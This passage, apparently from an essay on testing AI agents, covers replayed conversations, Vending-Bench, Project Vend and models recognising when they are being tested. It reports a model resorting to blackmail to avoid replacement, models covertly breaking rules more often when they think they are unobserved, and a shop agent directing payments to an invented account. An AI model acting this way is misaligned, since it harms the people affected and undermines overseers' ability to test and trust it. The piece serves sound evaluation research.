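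A developer can do something similar with its own stored conversations by deleting the model's last reply and having a new model write another. OpenAI described tests of this kind in late 2025. The conversations contain the mix of requests that users send, including combinations that no tester would think of, so they also suit forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. But the user in a stored conversation was replying to the old model and can't react to the new one. If the new reply involves an action, such as sending an email, the developer has to simulate the result, as in a laboratory test. And a test of 10,000 stored conversations is no more likely to catch a one-in-10-million failure than any other test of that size.

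People can respond to what a model does only when it is tested in real work. Two experiments from 2025 show how such a trial differs from a simulation. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and on average ended with more money than a person who tried the same task. But every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a test of input length alone would not have predicted them.

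In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

The simulated customers in Vending-Bench responded to prices but did not haggle, so the simulation did not test how far a customer can push the agent. This omission soon became apparent in the shop. But the shop was one run with one model, and its customers worked for the company that made the model and seem to have enjoyed provoking it. By repeating the simulation, Andon Labs learned that a model with a good average could still have disastrous runs. The two experiments used different models and tools, so the difference between their results does not measure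 the difference between simulation and reality.

Anthropic still uses Vending-Bench, and in a correction to its report on Claude Fable 5, it noted that the model did best on the test at "high" effort, not at "max" as first stated (Anthropic, 2026). Effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, is therefore another parameter worth testing separately at its maximum.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

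A car may respond differently to a dummy than to a person. Language models have a more general version of this problem, called test recognition. A model may detect that it is being tested, from clues such as an implausible company name or a temptation that is too convenient, and may then behave differently.

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real-world use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 test and real-world records from 61 sources and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

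There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated office job, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and found compromising information about the person responsible. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that this was probably a test.

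Those percentages alone do not prove that the model behaved better because it recognised the test. More careful reasoning in some runs might have led it both to suspect a test and to behave better. But in a joint study the same year, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research altered how aware the models were of being tested, and found that they covertly broke rules less often when awareness was raised and more often when it was lowered.

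If a model can recognise tests, a clean test record can understate its failure rate in service. Suppose that a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.05%. A tester who runs 299 tests has an 86% chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, when in service it is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would mostly make the tester more confident of the wrong figure, because the calculation is valid only if the model fails as often in tests as in service.

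Tests could also produce false alarms, because a model that treats a situation as a game might do things it would never do to a real person.

OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on test recognition. The update also covers "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade it. Counting such remarks is one of the few ways to measure test recognition, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra solves problems in fewer written steps. With less reasoning to read, the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

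Tests built from stored conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests, because nearly everything in them comes from ordinary use. OpenAI reported that its models seldom identified them as tests. They are least useful for testing high-stakes behavior, since few ordinary conversations give an agent the chance to do serious damage, and adding such a chance can give the model a clue that it is being tested.
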